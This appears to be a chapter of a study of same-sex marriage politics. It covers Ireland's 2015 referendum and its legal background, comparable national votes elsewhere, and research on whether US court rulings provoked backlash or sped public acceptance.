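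## Ireland's 2015 referendum and national votes elsewhere

On May 22, 2015, five weeks before *Obergefell*, Irish voters approved same-sex marriage by 62% to 38%. Roberts wanted to leave the same question to American voters. Sex between men had been a crime in Ireland until 1993.

### David Norris and the criminal law

Ireland's laws against sex between men dated from British rule. An 1861 statute punished anal sex with up to life imprisonment, an 1885 one punished "gross indecency" between men, and both remained in force after independence. In 1977 David Norris, who taught English at Trinity College Dublin and had helped found the Irish Gay Rights Movement, asked the courts to declare them invalid. Prosecutors had never charged him, and they were not pursuing consenting adults for private sex. But Norris testified that he had suffered from depression and fear, and a psychiatrist had advised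 him to move to a country with different laws.

Ireland's Supreme Court ruled against Norris in 1983, three to two. The majority relied on Christian teaching, the spread of venereal disease, and the harm that homosexual conduct supposedly did to marriage, according to the summary in the European Court of Human Rights' *Norris case* (1988). Norris took his complaint to that court, which hears claims that governments have broken the European human rights treaty. The Irish government answered that it had never used the laws against him, but the judges thought its policy could change. In October 1988 they found for Norris by eight to six, with the Irish judge dissenting, RTÉ reported.

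The Strasbourg court could not enforce its ruling, and Ireland's parliament did not repeal the offences until 1993. Still, judges from other countries had started the change after Ireland's highest court refused to. The 2015 campaign depended on thousands of people telling neighbors and strangers that they were gay, which would have been much harder if the men among them had still risked prosecution.

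### Why the government thought it needed a vote

The drafters of Ireland's 1937 constitution based its view of the family on Catholic natural law. Article 41 does not define marriage, but it calls the family a "moral institution" with rights older than any statute and requires the State to "guard with special care the institution of Marriage". It also banned divorce until 1995, when voters removed the ban by about 9,000 votes.

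Katherine Zappone and Ann Louise Gilligan, who lived in Ireland, married in Canada in 2003 and asked the Irish tax authority to treat them as a married couple. It refused because the tax acts referred to a "husband" and a "wife", and the couple sued. Before the case came to trial, parliament passed a law that barred same-sex couples from marrying.

In *Zappone & Anor -v- Revenue Commissioners & Ors* (2006), Justice Elizabeth Dunne of the Irish High Court ruled against Katherine Zappone and Ann Louise Gilligan. She accepted that judges could read the constitution in the light of current ideas, but saw "little evidence" that the consensus was changing as the couple claimed. Only a handful of countries and Massachusetts allowed same-sex marriage, and she took the new Irish statute barring it as a sign of opinion at home. She also held that the state could be cautious until researchers knew more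 about children's welfare, though she conceded there was no evidence of harm. Like Levinson in Hawaii, she made the couple's claim depend partly on how many other people already agreed with it. She hoped legislators would soon relieve the hardship that unmarried couples faced when a partner fell ill or died.

In 2010 parliament created civil partnership for same-sex couples only. It was particularly valuable to couples with one partner from outside the European Union, because they could now live together in Ireland. But it did not recognise the couples' children or allow partners to adopt jointly. The law split the gay rights movement. The Gay and Lesbian Equality Network saw it as a step towards marriage, while Zappone and Gilligan called it separate and unequal.

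Dunne had held that the constitution did not require same-sex marriage, which left open whether parliament could legalize it by statute. Some Irish law professors thought it could, since Dunne had relied on a statute for the meaning of marriage and parliament could pass a different one. Doyle, a law professor at Trinity College, disagrees in *Minority Rights and Democratic Consensus* (2020). He thinks the traditional family in Article 41 was so clearly a man, a woman and their children that the courts would have struck down such a law. The attorney general also advised that an amendment was necessary, and Irish governments do not introduce bills that the attorney general considers unconstitutional.

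Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland*, emphasize politics more. They suggest that cautious ministers did not want to pass a law, lose in the Supreme Court and have to hold a referendum anyway. The two accounts are compatible, but it matters how much choice the government had, because criticizing it for putting a minority's rights to a vote makes less sense if it had no other way to secure them.

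### The Convention on the Constitution

Labour and Fine Gael, which formed a coalition in 2011, did not agree about same-sex marriage. Labour had promised it in its manifesto. Fine Gael, the larger and more conservative party, had not, and its leader, the new prime minister Enda Kenny, avoided giving an opinion. The coalition passed the question, with several others, to a new body, the Convention on the Constitution.

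The Convention had 100 members, including its chair, Tom Arnold. A polling company picked 66 citizens at random from the electoral register, balancing them by sex, age, region and social class. Political parties chose the other 33 members, 29 from the Irish parliament and four from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

Ireland's Constitutional Convention took up same-sex marriage over the weekend of April 13 and 14, 2013, after receiving more than a thousand submissions. According to its *Third Report of the Convention on the Constitution* (2013), lawyers first explained the existing law and what would have to change. Advocates for each side then had half an hour to speak. The supporters included adult children of same-sex couples, and the opponents included a Catholic bishop, Leo O'Reilly. Members questioned the speakers, argued in small groups and reported back to the full Convention. On Sunday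 they discussed the wording of the ballot before they voted.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage in the constitution? | 79 yes, 19 no, 1 no opinion |
| Should the amendment require a law or only permit one? | 78 require, 17 permit, 1 no opinion |
| Pass new laws on parentage and guardianship to match? | 81 yes, 12 no, 2 no opinion |

At least 45 of the 66 citizens must have voted yes to produce this result, even if all 33 politicians and the chairman also did.

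The Convention could only make recommendations, and the coalition had not promised a referendum on marriage. Elkink and his colleagues think the size of the vote and the publicity around it pushed Kenny, whom they describe as instinctively conservative, into supporting the change. Because the Convention included members from every party, it was also awkward for any party to oppose the result. The cabinet settled its response on November 5, 2013, a minister told parliament (Oireachtas, *Third Report of the Constitutional Convention*, 2013), and in December it promised a referendum by mid-2015. David Farrell and Jane Suiter, who co-wrote the study with Elkink, had been on the Convention's academic team, so they had some stake in its reputation. But Kenny's change of position is on record, and he went on to campaign among voters whom Labour could not easily reach.

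### The campaign

Under the proposed amendment, two people could marry "without distinction as to their sex". Parliament approved it in March 2015, and every party in the lower house backed it, although some Fianna Fáil members were unhappy.

The rival gay organizations campaigned together as Yes Equality. Their reconciliation is a main theme of Atlantic Philanthropies' *Marriage Equality Case Study* (2018). It is an insider's history, because the foundation had funded Irish gay rights groups for years, and opponents complained about that money during the campaign. Irish governments may not spend public funds to promote one side of a referendum, and broadcasters have to give each side equal time. These rules gave the No side a hearing it would not otherwise have had, because it lacked party support.

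Yes Equality's posters mentioned fairness and equality, but at the door its volunteers told voters about their own lives. Students filmed themselves telephoning their grandmothers to ask for a Yes vote. Newspapers reported that a registration drive had added about 60,000 people to the rolls, and young emigrants flew home to vote. The American campaigns of 2012 had also moved from arguing about rights to telling personal stories.

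The No campaign mostly avoided attacking gay couples. It argued that civil partnership already protected them and that children deserved a mother and a father. One poster read "Surrogacy? She needs her mother for life not just for 9 months". Some of these messages caused trouble for the campaign. A bishop argued on the radio that adoption law should prefer a mother and a father. Seán Fleming, a Fianna Fáil member of parliament whose father had died when he was two, objected that this made his widowed mother second-best. Another poster used a stock photograph of a smiling family, and the parents in it turned out to support same-sex marriage.

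Supporters answered that the amendment had nothing to do with children, and that parliament had passed a separate act letting unmarried couples adopt. This was legally correct, but the No side had a stronger case than the answer suggested. Gerard Durcan, the senior lawyer who briefed the Convention, had told its members that any amendment would have to deal with arrangements for children or let legislators do so. The act became law only weeks before the vote. Doyle, who supported the amendment, calls the timing partly a dodge and thinks parliament should have acted years earlier, so that voters could see how families headed by same-sex couples were doing.

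The amendment passed by 1,201,607 votes to 734,300, on a turnout of 60.52%, according to Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*. Turnout was the highest for an Irish referendum in twenty years. Nearly 75% voted yes in Dublin South East. Donegal South-West voted yes by 33 votes, and Roscommon-South Leitrim was the only constituency to vote no (RTÉ). Polls shortly before the vote had put the Yes side near 70% among decided voters, so opponents did better than the polls suggested, as Egan had found they did in American states.

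### Who voted yes, and why

Elkink and his colleagues surveyed 1,006 adults by telephone in the week after the vote. Of these, 87% said they had voted, and 71% of those voters said they had voted yes. Both figures are well above the actual turnout and yes share, so the differences between groups are more useful than the totals.

Age was the most important demographic difference, with support falling steadily from the youngest voters to the oldest. To test whether people become more conservative as they age, the researchers compared the result with a 1992 referendum on abortion information and travel, moving each 1992 age group forward 23 years. People who had been 18 to 24 in 1992 voted in 2015 much like others in their forties, while those who had reached voting age since were more liberal. This is reasonable evidence of a generational change, though the two referendums asked about different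 things. *Young people voted in droves for marriage equality in Ireland*, an article by the same researchers (Reidy, Elkink and colleagues, 2015), adds in its headline that the measure "would have won without them".

Farmers were less likely than others to vote yes, but the survey found no difference between the working, middle and upper classes. In earlier referendums on divorce and abortion, poorer voters had been an important part of the conservative vote. The gap between town and country was small.

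The doorstep campaign seems to have brought out supporters without converting opponents. About a quarter of survey respondents had met a canvasser, usually from the Yes side. People visited by Yes canvassers were more likely to vote, but no more likely to vote yes. Long talks with a gay son or colleague may have mattered more, but the survey can't measure their effect because respondents were asked only about canvassers.

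People who knew more about the Convention were somewhat more likely to vote yes, even after allowing for age, attitudes and other knowledge. The researchers take this as a sign that the Convention influenced the wider public, but people who liked the proposal may have paid more attention to how it came about. The finding that better-informed voters favored the amendment has a similar weakness. Two of the four test statements were false claims about clergy and adoption that helped the No side, so a voter who believed the Yes campaign would have scored well without knowing much else.

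### Six other places

In most other countries that legalized same-sex marriage, legislators did it without a referendum. Where the public voted, the results varied widely.

| Place | Date and type of vote | For same-sex marriage | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | December 2013, constitutional ban | 34% | 38% |
| Ireland | May 2015, constitutional amendment | 62% | 61% |
| Slovenia | December 2015, law passed by parliament | 37% | 36% |
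| Bermuda | June 2016, advisory | 31% | 47% |
| Australia | Autumn 2017, postal survey | 62% | 80% |
| Taiwan | November 2018, three initiatives | about 30% | about 55% |
| Switzerland | September 2021, law passed by parliament | 64% | 53% |

Croatia's vote most resembled the American bans of 2004. A Catholic-backed group, In the Name of the Family, collected some 700,000 signatures to define marriage in the constitution as the union of a woman and a man. Croatian law already limited marriage to a man and a woman, but the sponsors wanted to stop a future parliament from changing it. The center-left government opposed the ban, but voters approved it. The following year the government gave same-sex couples a registered partnership with most of the rights of marriage.

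Slovenia had registered same-sex partnerships since 2006. In 2012 voters rejected a family code that would have expanded these couples' rights, by 55% to 45%, and in December 2015 they rejected a same-sex marriage law, by 63% to 37%. Under the constitution, voters can block a law only if the No side wins and at least a fifth of the electorate votes no, and in 2015 about 23% did. In 2022 the constitutional court ruled, six to three, that excluding same-sex couples from marriage and joint adoption was discrimination. The ruling took effect at once, and parliament changed the law that October. The ruling went against majority opinion if the 2015 result still reflected public opinion, but this is uncertain because Slovenians did not vote again.

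In May 2017 Taiwan's constitutional court held that the Civil Code violated the constitution by excluding same-sex couples from marriage, and gave legislators two years to fix it. If they did nothing, couples could marry under the existing code. Opponents then used initiatives to limit what the legislators could do. *Preference about Laws for the Legal Recognition of Same-Sex Relationships* (Yen, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 70% of voters wanted the Civil Code to reserve marriage for a man and a woman, 58% wanted to protect same-sex couples through a different law, and 30% supported a rival initiative for marriage within the code. Other published counts are two or three percentage points higher.

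In May 2019 Taiwan's legislators passed a separate statute that let same-sex couples marry without amending the Civil Code. It gave them most of the rights of other married couples. The statute met the court's deadline and complied with the second initiative, though many who voted for the first initiative had surely not wanted same-sex marriage at all. Massachusetts's court had ruled out a similar compromise in 2004, but unlike that one, Taiwan's separate law allowed couples to marry.

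Yen and his colleagues also ran two surveys through Facebook advertisements, one in January 2017 and one just after the vote. Among heterosexuals who supported legal recognition, the share who preferred to change the Civil Code fell from 64.5% to 51.5%. Among gay, bisexual and other non-heterosexual supporters, it fell from 78.9% to 58.4%. Perhaps the defeat persuaded some people to settle for less, but the second survey may have reached different people from the first. The respondents also probably didn't represent voters as a whole, since more than nine in ten in both surveys favored recognition, while most voters rejected same-sex marriage within the code.

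Bermuda, a self-governing British territory, held a referendum in June 2016 with separate questions on same-sex marriage and civil unions. Voters rejected same-sex marriage by 69% to 31% and civil unions by 63% to 37%, but the result was invalid because turnout fell short of the required 50%. A poll that month found 52% in favor of civil unions. In May 2017 a judge ruled that the island's human rights law entitled same-sex couples to marry. In response, legislators passed an act that ended new same-sex marriages and offered domestic partnerships. Local courts ruled the ban unconstitutional in 2018, but in March 2022 the Privy Council in London, Bermuda's final court of appeal, upheld it by four to one.

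Australia's High Court confirmed in 2013 that parliament could legalize same-sex marriage by ordinary statute, but the governing coalition was too divided to do so. It promised a compulsory national vote, and when the Senate refused to authorize one, the government had the statistics bureau post a voluntary survey to every voter. Nearly 80% replied, and 61.6% of them said yes. Doyle complains that the survey let politicians avoid responsibility and hindered agreement in parliament. The result still seems to have produced agreement, since only four members of the lower house voted against the bill that December.

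In Switzerland, parliament passed a same-sex marriage law in December 2020, and opponents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. They objected particularly to giving married lesbian couples access to sperm donation. The law won in all 26 cantons. Swiss voters had already approved registered partnerships in 2005, with 58% of the vote.

### What separated the winners from the losers

The most popular explanation for the yes votes is that these countries already recognized same-sex couples. Ireland and Switzerland had partnership laws, and Australia treated unmarried same-sex couples much like other unmarried couples. Doyle thinks the Irish partnerships helped because they brought favorable media coverage, and people soon began calling the partners husbands and wives. But a partnership law was not enough in Slovenia, which had registered partnerships for nearly ten years and whose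 voters said no twice.

Party support fits the results better. In Ireland, Australia and Switzerland, the head of government or the cabinet backed same-sex marriage, as did most of the large parties or their leaders. The main opposition party in Croatia supported the ban, its counterpart in Slovenia opposed the law, and Taiwan's ruling party was split. But Enda Kenny, Ireland's prime minister, came to support same-sex marriage when surveys already showed a majority in favor, so the parties may have been following voters more than leading them.

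Only Ireland had a citizens' convention, and one case is not enough to tell whether it changed the outcome. A later Irish vote is a reason not to give it too much credit. In March 2024 the government asked voters to extend Article 41's definition of the family to "durable relationships" outside marriage. A citizens' assembly had recommended widening the definition, and all the large parties backed the change, but voters rejected it by 68% to 32%.

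Question wording seems to have mattered least. The questions in Taiwan's first and third initiatives were nearly opposite, and the shares in favor, 70% and 30%, add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if voters understood both. Slovenians rejected a bill whose purpose was plain. But wording did determine which compromises voters could choose. Taiwan's second initiative offered one, and Croatia's ban left room for a partnership law.

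The simplest explanation is that same-sex marriage won where most people already supported it, but that is hard to separate from how each vote came about. The Irish government chose its date after favorable polls, while opponents forced the votes in Croatia, Slovenia and Taiwan when they expected to win. Opponents also forced the Swiss vote, and lost. With seven places and at least five overlapping explanations, more than one explanation fits the results, and adding cases does not make the pattern clearer. In Slovakia in 2015 and Romania in 2018, measures against same-sex marriage failed because only about a fifth of voters turned out. In Cuba in 2022, about two-thirds of voters approved a family code that included same-sex marriage, in a one-party state that campaigned for it.

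### Should a minority's rights depend on a vote?

Many gay rights supporters abroad celebrated the Irish result but disliked the method. The political scientist Omar Encarnación, writing in *Foreign Affairs* a week later, called it an indignity to submit the civil rights of a long-oppressed minority to a public vote. He objected partly on principle, arguing that a couple with a right to marry should not need a million strangers to agree, and that people who already have the right never had to ask for it.

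Referendum campaigns can also distress the people whose rights are being voted on. For months, Irish gay parents and their children saw posters implying that their families were deficient. Australian researchers whom Doyle cites found that gay, lesbian and bisexual people who met more negative messages during the postal survey reported more psychological distress, though visible public support offset some of it. Legislative debates and court cases also attract hostile comment, but it rarely appears on posters outside schools.

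Doyle concedes these costs but replies that, unlike a judge's ruling, the vote made every voter think about gay people. Most decided in their favor, he argues, and opponents could not blame an out-of-touch elite. Kenny made a similar point in his Dublin Castle speech, describing a private ballot as a "public statement" (Department of Foreign Affairs, *Ireland passes marriage equality referendum*, 2015). The result is also hard to undo, because only another popular vote could reverse it (New Statesman, 2015). There has been no serious attempt to hold one.

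Critics of *Obergefell* could use the Irish case to support Roberts, who thought a victory by persuasion would bring fuller acceptance, but it supports him only when the minority wins. A popular mandate settles a question just as firmly when the minority loses. Croatia's constitution still bans same-sex marriage, and parliament cannot lift the ban by ordinary statute. If about one in eight Irish voters had switched from yes to no, the same argument for respecting the people's decision would have justified leaving Zappone and Gilligan unmarried in Irish law.

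Doyle does not recommend the Irish method to other countries. He thinks Ireland benefited because politicians had to take responsibility for an amendment they believed they needed, and then persuade the public to accept it. Where a government can legislate, he sees little reason to put gay citizens through a campaign. The other cases mostly support that advice, and they weaken the claim that only a popular vote can make same-sex marriage last. Taiwan's law has survived although most voters had opposed same-sex marriage within the Civil Code six months before it passed, and Slovenia's has survived although voters had rejected an earlier version.

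## Whether the rulings hastened or delayed acceptance

Several American scholars who supported gay rights expected early court victories to strengthen the opposition, because judges would be moving ahead of the public. They argued that the movement would have done better to wait.

### The charge against the lawsuits

In 2005 Michael Klarman compared *Goodridge* with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. In his account, *Brown* pushed white Southern politics toward hard-line segregationists and left little room for moderates. Siegel (2016), in *Same-Sex Marriage and Backlash*, quotes his three reasons for such reactions. A ruling draws attention to an issue many people had ignored. It angers people who feel that outsiders or "activist judges" have taken a decision away from them. It also changes the order in which reforms would otherwise have come.

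Third, by the early 1990s most of the movement's demands had strong public support, including decriminalizing sodomy, banning job discrimination against gay people and giving partners some benefits, but same-sex marriage had very little. Klarman thought that lawsuits had made the least popular demand the most prominent, which endangered the others.

Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist, doubted that courts could bring about much social change. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991) he credited the desegregation of Southern schools to federal civil rights laws rather than to *Brown*. In the 2008 edition he added eighty pages on same-sex marriage. He argued that a court can help only after political and social change has brought a country most of the way to a reform, and that until then lawsuits divert a movement from organizing and registering voters. He wrote that the advocates' cause "would have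 been better served if they had never brought litigation", or had lost.

Some gay rights supporters agreed. The historian John D'Emilio called the marriage campaign an "unmitigated disaster" in 2006, because it had produced so many new laws against gay people.

Rosenberg's two claims seem to conflict, since a court too weak to change society should also be too weak to set off a national reaction. He can answer that judges lack the means to deliver what plaintiffs want but can still frighten opponents into acting. Hawaii fits that answer well, because its couples won in court but never received licences, and Congress and more than thirty states legislated against them.

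### What the lawsuits delivered

In *Beyond Backlash*, Thomas Keck first replies that officials usually obeyed the courts. Vermont, Massachusetts and New Jersey all gave same-sex couples what the state courts had ordered. A ruling also shifted the burden of legislating to opponents, so supporters in Massachusetts no longer had to pass a change in the law and only had to block one. More than 6,000 couples married there in the first eight months, and many of them lobbied to protect their marriages.

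Keck thinks the rulings also raised expectations. Before *Baehr*, few gay couples imagined that they could marry, and each victory encouraged others to organize or sue. The rulings forced the subject onto legislators' agendas as well. No state legislature had passed even a limited domestic partnership bill before 1993, but legislators in twelve states voted to expand same-sex couples' rights between 1997 and 2008.

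Polls give some support to his argument that the demand for marriage made lesser rights look moderate, as it had in Hawaii. When Gallup asked in 1989 whether homosexual couples should have the same legal rights as married couples, 23% said yes. After the Vermont ruling, 40% supported equal rights for committed gay partners, and after *Goodridge* as many as 56% supported civil unions. The questions differed, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

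Keck also counted state policies when the Hawaii court ruled and again fifteen years later.

| Policy | May 1993 | November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| States that made consensual sodomy a crime | 23 | 0 |
| States with hate crime laws covering sexual orientation or gender identity | 11 | 32 |
| States that barred private employers from firing people for their sexual orientation | 8 | 20 |
| States that gave health benefits to their employees' same-sex partners | 0 | 15 |
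| States with a broader set of rights for same-sex couples | 0 | 11 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the marriage cases wrecked the rest of the gay rights agenda, but they do not show that the cases caused the gains. Legislators expanded hate crime laws largely in response to the 1998 murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming, and other lawsuits ended the sodomy laws.

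The history of state laws against job discrimination gives Klarman some support. Six states expanded their protections in the two years before *Baehr*, and only four did in the six years after it. In 2003 early reports blamed *Goodridge* for sinking an antidiscrimination bill in Illinois, although legislators there passed a stronger one within three years. In 2007, months after New Jersey's court had ordered equal benefits for same-sex couples, five states expanded their protections. The marriage fight may have caused the slowdown in the 1990s, but the slowdown was temporary.

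Avoiding the courts would not have prevented a reaction either. In 1977 the singer Anita Bryant led a successful campaign to repeal a ban on discrimination passed by elected commissioners in Dade County, Florida, and the state then barred gay people from adopting. Between 1993 and 2008, opponents tried to overturn partnership policies in at least 28 local jurisdictions, by ballot or by lawsuit, and succeeded in nine. Keck does not compare these policies with similar ones that came from courts, so he shows that legislative victories also provoked opponents, but not that they did so equally.

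### The missing counterfactual

To show that lawsuits delayed same-sex marriage, critics have to explain what would have happened without them. Cummings and NeJaime (2011), in *Lawyering for Marriage Equality*, argue that the critics don't do this. They studied California, where the movement's lawyers had repeatedly decided not to sue for marriage rights, most recently at a 2003 meeting in Los Angeles. The lawyers thought they might win, but expected voters to reverse the ruling. Instead of suing, they expanded domestic partnerships through the legislature. They ended up litigating over marriage after San Francisco's mayor began issuing licences and opponents sued to stop him.

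Cummings and NeJaime also question whether the court's 2008 ruling caused Proposition 8. Its sponsors were organizing before the marriage litigation began. A Los Angeles Times poll found 54% support for a ban just after the ruling, but the Field Poll found only 42% in July and 38% in September. Support rose after the television campaign started on September 29. The first advertisement criticized four judges for ignoring four million voters, and also raised schools and churches. The next three, which ran for most of October, were only about schools and did not mention the court.

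The order of the advertisements shows what the campaign's consultants thought would persuade undecided voters, but less about why other people had signed petitions, given money or volunteered months earlier. The ruling probably mattered more to these early supporters, and Cummings and NeJaime acknowledge that sponsors used the court hearing to raise funds.

Their better evidence concerns what would have happened if Governor Schwarzenegger had signed the legislature's marriage bill. Opponents were already trying to put a ban on the 2006 ballot, and one of their leaders, Randy Thomasson, predicted that passing the bill would "ignite the majority of California". In Maine, where legislators had acted without a court order, the repeal campaign complained about a "handful of politicians" instead of a handful of judges. Both states would almost certainly have had a ballot fight with or without a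 court ruling. The argument applies less easily to Georgia or Ohio, where legislators were never going to pass a marriage bill and voters were reacting to events elsewhere.

People who credit the rulings with changing opinion also lack a counterfactual. Britain offers a rough comparison, because Parliament created civil partnerships in 2004 and legalized same-sex marriage in England and Wales in 2013 without a court order. In the British Social Attitudes survey, support for same-sex marriage rose from 47% in 2007 to about 60% in 2014. In the General Social Survey, American support rose from 39% in 2008 to 56% in 2014. Britain is less religious and started ahead, but support there grew at a similar pace, which suggests that much of the American change would have come without the rulings.

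Siegel, a law professor at Yale, thinks conflict over the courts helped change opinion. In her account, the early rulings made a small minority's claim impossible to ignore and forced both sides to justify themselves to people who disagreed with them. The rulings also let same-sex couples marry, so other Americans could observe their marriages. In the 1980s and 1990s, opponents commonly called gay relationships immoral. By the 2000s, their lawyers were arguing that heterosexual couples needed marriage because they could have children by accident, and that legislatures rather than judges should decide the issue. Siegel sees that shift as a sign of growing respect for gay people.

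The arguments against same-sex marriage did change, as shown by the contrast between the Minnesota court's appeal to Genesis in 1971 and Roberts's dissent in 2015. Lawyers had a professional reason to change them, because moral disapproval no longer worked well as a legal defense after *Romer* and *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 ruling that struck down the last sodomy laws. This supports Siegel's view that court rulings changed the terms of debate. It is weaker evidence that the new arguments changed ordinary people's beliefs, which Siegel does not try to measure.

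### Did people turn against gay rights?

*Opinion backlash* is a lasting shift in public opinion against a group or policy, caused by a gain for that group or policy. *Countermobilization* is when opponents organize, raise money and pass laws in response to a gain, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. Both can hurt a movement, but showing that each occurred requires different evidence.

The best evidence of opinion backlash comes from the months after *Lawrence*. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought gay sex should be legal fell from 60% in May 2003 to about 50% in July, and did not recover until about 2007. Support for same-sex marriage also fell, from 35% in Pew's 2001 polling to about 30% in 2004, and was back near 35% by 2006. The ruling was not the only influence, because there was also a national argument that summer about where it would lead, but the drop in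 Gallup's polls was too large and lasted too long for critics of the backlash argument to dismiss.

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues later looked for the same effect in an online experiment. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* defines backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion caused by an event that threatens the status quo. Participants read one of four invented news stories. One reported that an Oregon court had legalized gay rights, another that the state legislature had, and a third described a pride parade. The fourth, about gun control, served as a comparison. Participants were then asked how warmly they felt toward gay people, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

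Bishin and his colleagues found that the stories about gay rights did not make people more hostile, even in groups predisposed to dislike gay people. In June 2013, within days of *Windsor* and the Proposition 8 decision, they gave the gun control version to a new sample and again found no drop in support. The comparison between the court and the legislature bears directly on Klarman's view that a judicial ruling would provoke more anger than a law. But a short invented story about Oregon is a mild stimulus, and a survey taken within days of a ruling cannot detect a reaction that builds over months, as the one in Massachusetts seems to have done.

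The Iowa ruling allowed a more realistic test. Rebecca Kreitzer, Allison Hamilton and Caroline Tolbert surveyed Iowa voters shortly before *Varnum* and interviewed the same people again just afterwards. According to *Elite Mobilization* (2019), a later article by Bishin's group, support for same-sex marriage went from 26.8% to 28.7%, and had reached about 36% by March 2011. The first change is too small to mean much, but a backlash would have lowered support, and the justices were far ahead of public opinion in the state. Because the same people were interviewed both times, the increase can't be explained by a second sample that happened to be more liberal.

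Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay set out four possible responses to a change in marriage law, which Drabble, Wootton and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, list in a review of research:

- Backlash: people turn against the policy and the group.
- Legitimacy: the new law persuades some people that the policy is acceptable.
- Polarization: supporters and opponents move further apart.
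- Consensus: opinion hardly reacts, because the law reflects a change that has already taken place.

Flores and Barclay compared people's views before and after the law changed. *Elite Mobilization* reports that they found little change, and that it came from opponents becoming more accepting. This fits the legitimacy explanation better than backlash or polarization, though a small change among opponents would not have moved national opinion far.

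In a later article, *Policy Backlash*, Barclay and Flores (2017) argue that researchers should look for backlash inside the state that changed its law, because new bans in other states could be ordinary policy diffusion, in which one state copies another. To look for it, they estimated opinion in all fifty states for each year from 1992 to 2015. Their rule makes the statistics cleaner, but it sets aside much of the original complaint, since Klarman's main examples of harm were in states other than Massachusetts. Nobody disputes that voters in those states had *Goodridge* in mind.

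### Norms after *Obergefell*

People may update their beliefs about what others think without changing their own views. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, psychologists at Princeton, tested this in an experiment before the *Obergefell* ruling. They led some participants to believe that the Supreme Court would probably rule for same-sex couples. Those participants thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and became somewhat more supportive themselves.

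Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the actual decision. After the ruling, participants thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes stayed the same. This is better evidence of the ruling's effect than the experiment was, because participants were reacting to real news. A change in perceived norms can still affect behavior, for instance by making someone less willing to tell an antigay joke at work, but it cannot explain the rise in support that polls recorded.

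*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) used far more data, about a million responses over twelve years. Volunteers visited a research website, reported their feelings toward gay people, and took an implicit association test. The test times how quickly people pair words or images of gay and straight people with good or bad words, on the theory that people are quicker to pair things they associate more strongly. Roy, Hehman and Axt (2023) note in *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* that individuals' scores on a race version of the test were fairly unstable over two months, while the group average hardly moved. It therefore makes more sense to use the test for state averages than for individual scores.

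Because states legalized same-sex marriage at different times, the researchers could compare each state's trend in bias before and after legalization. Bias was already falling, and it then fell roughly twice as fast, Courthouse News reported. Roy and colleagues cite a European study with a similar pattern.

In the fifteen states that got same-sex marriage only through the national ruling, however, antigay bias rose after *Obergefell*. This is the clearest recent sign of a backlash in public opinion, and it appeared where opponents of the ruling would have expected it. Eric Hehman, who co-wrote the study, suggested in a statement from McGill University (2019) that support in those states had not yet reached a tipping point at which most people would accept the decision.

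The result mostly compares states that changed earlier with states that changed last, which were also among the most conservative. It is not a contrast between legislatures and judges, although Ofosu and his colleagues write of states that passed "legislation" locally. By June 2015 legislators and voters had brought in same-sex marriage in only eleven states, and federal courts had brought it to about twenty more. Since the group where bias rose has only fifteen states, most of the states where a federal judge had overruled voters must be in the group where bias fell faster.

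The website's visitors also chose to take part, so they did not represent their states, and the study covered only a short period after *Obergefell*, which overlapped with the 2016 presidential campaign. Hehman acknowledged that laws and attitudes may influence each other. The study makes it plausible that legalization speeds up acceptance where acceptance is already growing, and that a national ruling can briefly reduce it elsewhere.

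### Who organized the opposition

If public opinion mostly did not turn against same-sex marriage after the rulings, its long series of ballot defeats needs another explanation. Bishin's group argues in *Elite Mobilization* that national organizations and wealthy donors led the opposition and mobilized people who already disapproved. Conservative Christian leaders founded what became the Arlington Group in June 2003, five months before *Goodridge*. The group set out to pass the Federal Marriage Amendment and to put bans on the ballot in thirteen states. In 1996, a similar coalition had promoted model laws that 41 states considered within a year.

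The group tested its theory on the 2010 removal of three Iowa justices, which newspapers had called a classic backlash. A spontaneous public revolt should draw many small donations from within the state. The campaign against the justices reported six contributions totaling $990,851, and only about 18% of it came from Iowa.

| Iowa campaign, 2010 | Contributors | Share of money from Iowa |
|---|---|---|
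| Against the three justices | 6 | about 18% |
| Roxanne Conlin, losing candidate for U.S. Senate | 1,623 | about 60% |
| Terry Branstad, winning candidate for governor | 13,995 | about 76% |

Bishin's group also studied who voted on the justices, whose names were on the back of the ballot. In 2002, about 405,000 people who voted for governor skipped the question about Justice Streit. In 2010, only about 149,000 did. Participation rose most in counties with many evangelical church members, whose pastors, along with advertisements, had told them to turn the ballot over. Kreitzer's panel supports this reading. In it, 55% of evangelicals called same-sex marriage a very important or the most important issue, compared with 25% of other Iowans, although both groups had heard about the ruling equally.

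The money shows who paid for the campaign, but not that ordinary opponents were passive. About 250,000 fewer people skipped the question than in 2002, and leaders could not have mobilized people who did not care. County figures also cannot show how individuals voted.

More important, none of this contradicts Klarman's original claim that rulings "mobilize opponents, undercut moderates, and retard the cause". A movement can lose a string of elections because its opponents are better organized and more motivated, even if nobody has become more hostile. Gay rights advocates still had reason to care whether they were losing to better organization or to growing hostility, because organized opponents could lose the next election as public opinion changed, but a public that had turned against gay people would have to be won back.

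### What else changed people's minds

National support can rise because people change their minds, or because younger and more supportive adults replace older ones. Researchers can separate the two by fitting an equation to many years of survey answers:

support = a + b × (survey year) + c × (year of birth)

Here *b* measures how much support changed each year among people born in the same year, and *c* measures how much support increases with each later birth year. Multiplying *b* by the number of years between surveys gives the part of the rise that came from changed minds. Multiplying *c* by the increase in the average year of birth gives the part that came from turnover. The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach applied this kind of decomposition to the General Social Survey from 1988 on and found that roughly two-thirds of the rise came from changed minds.

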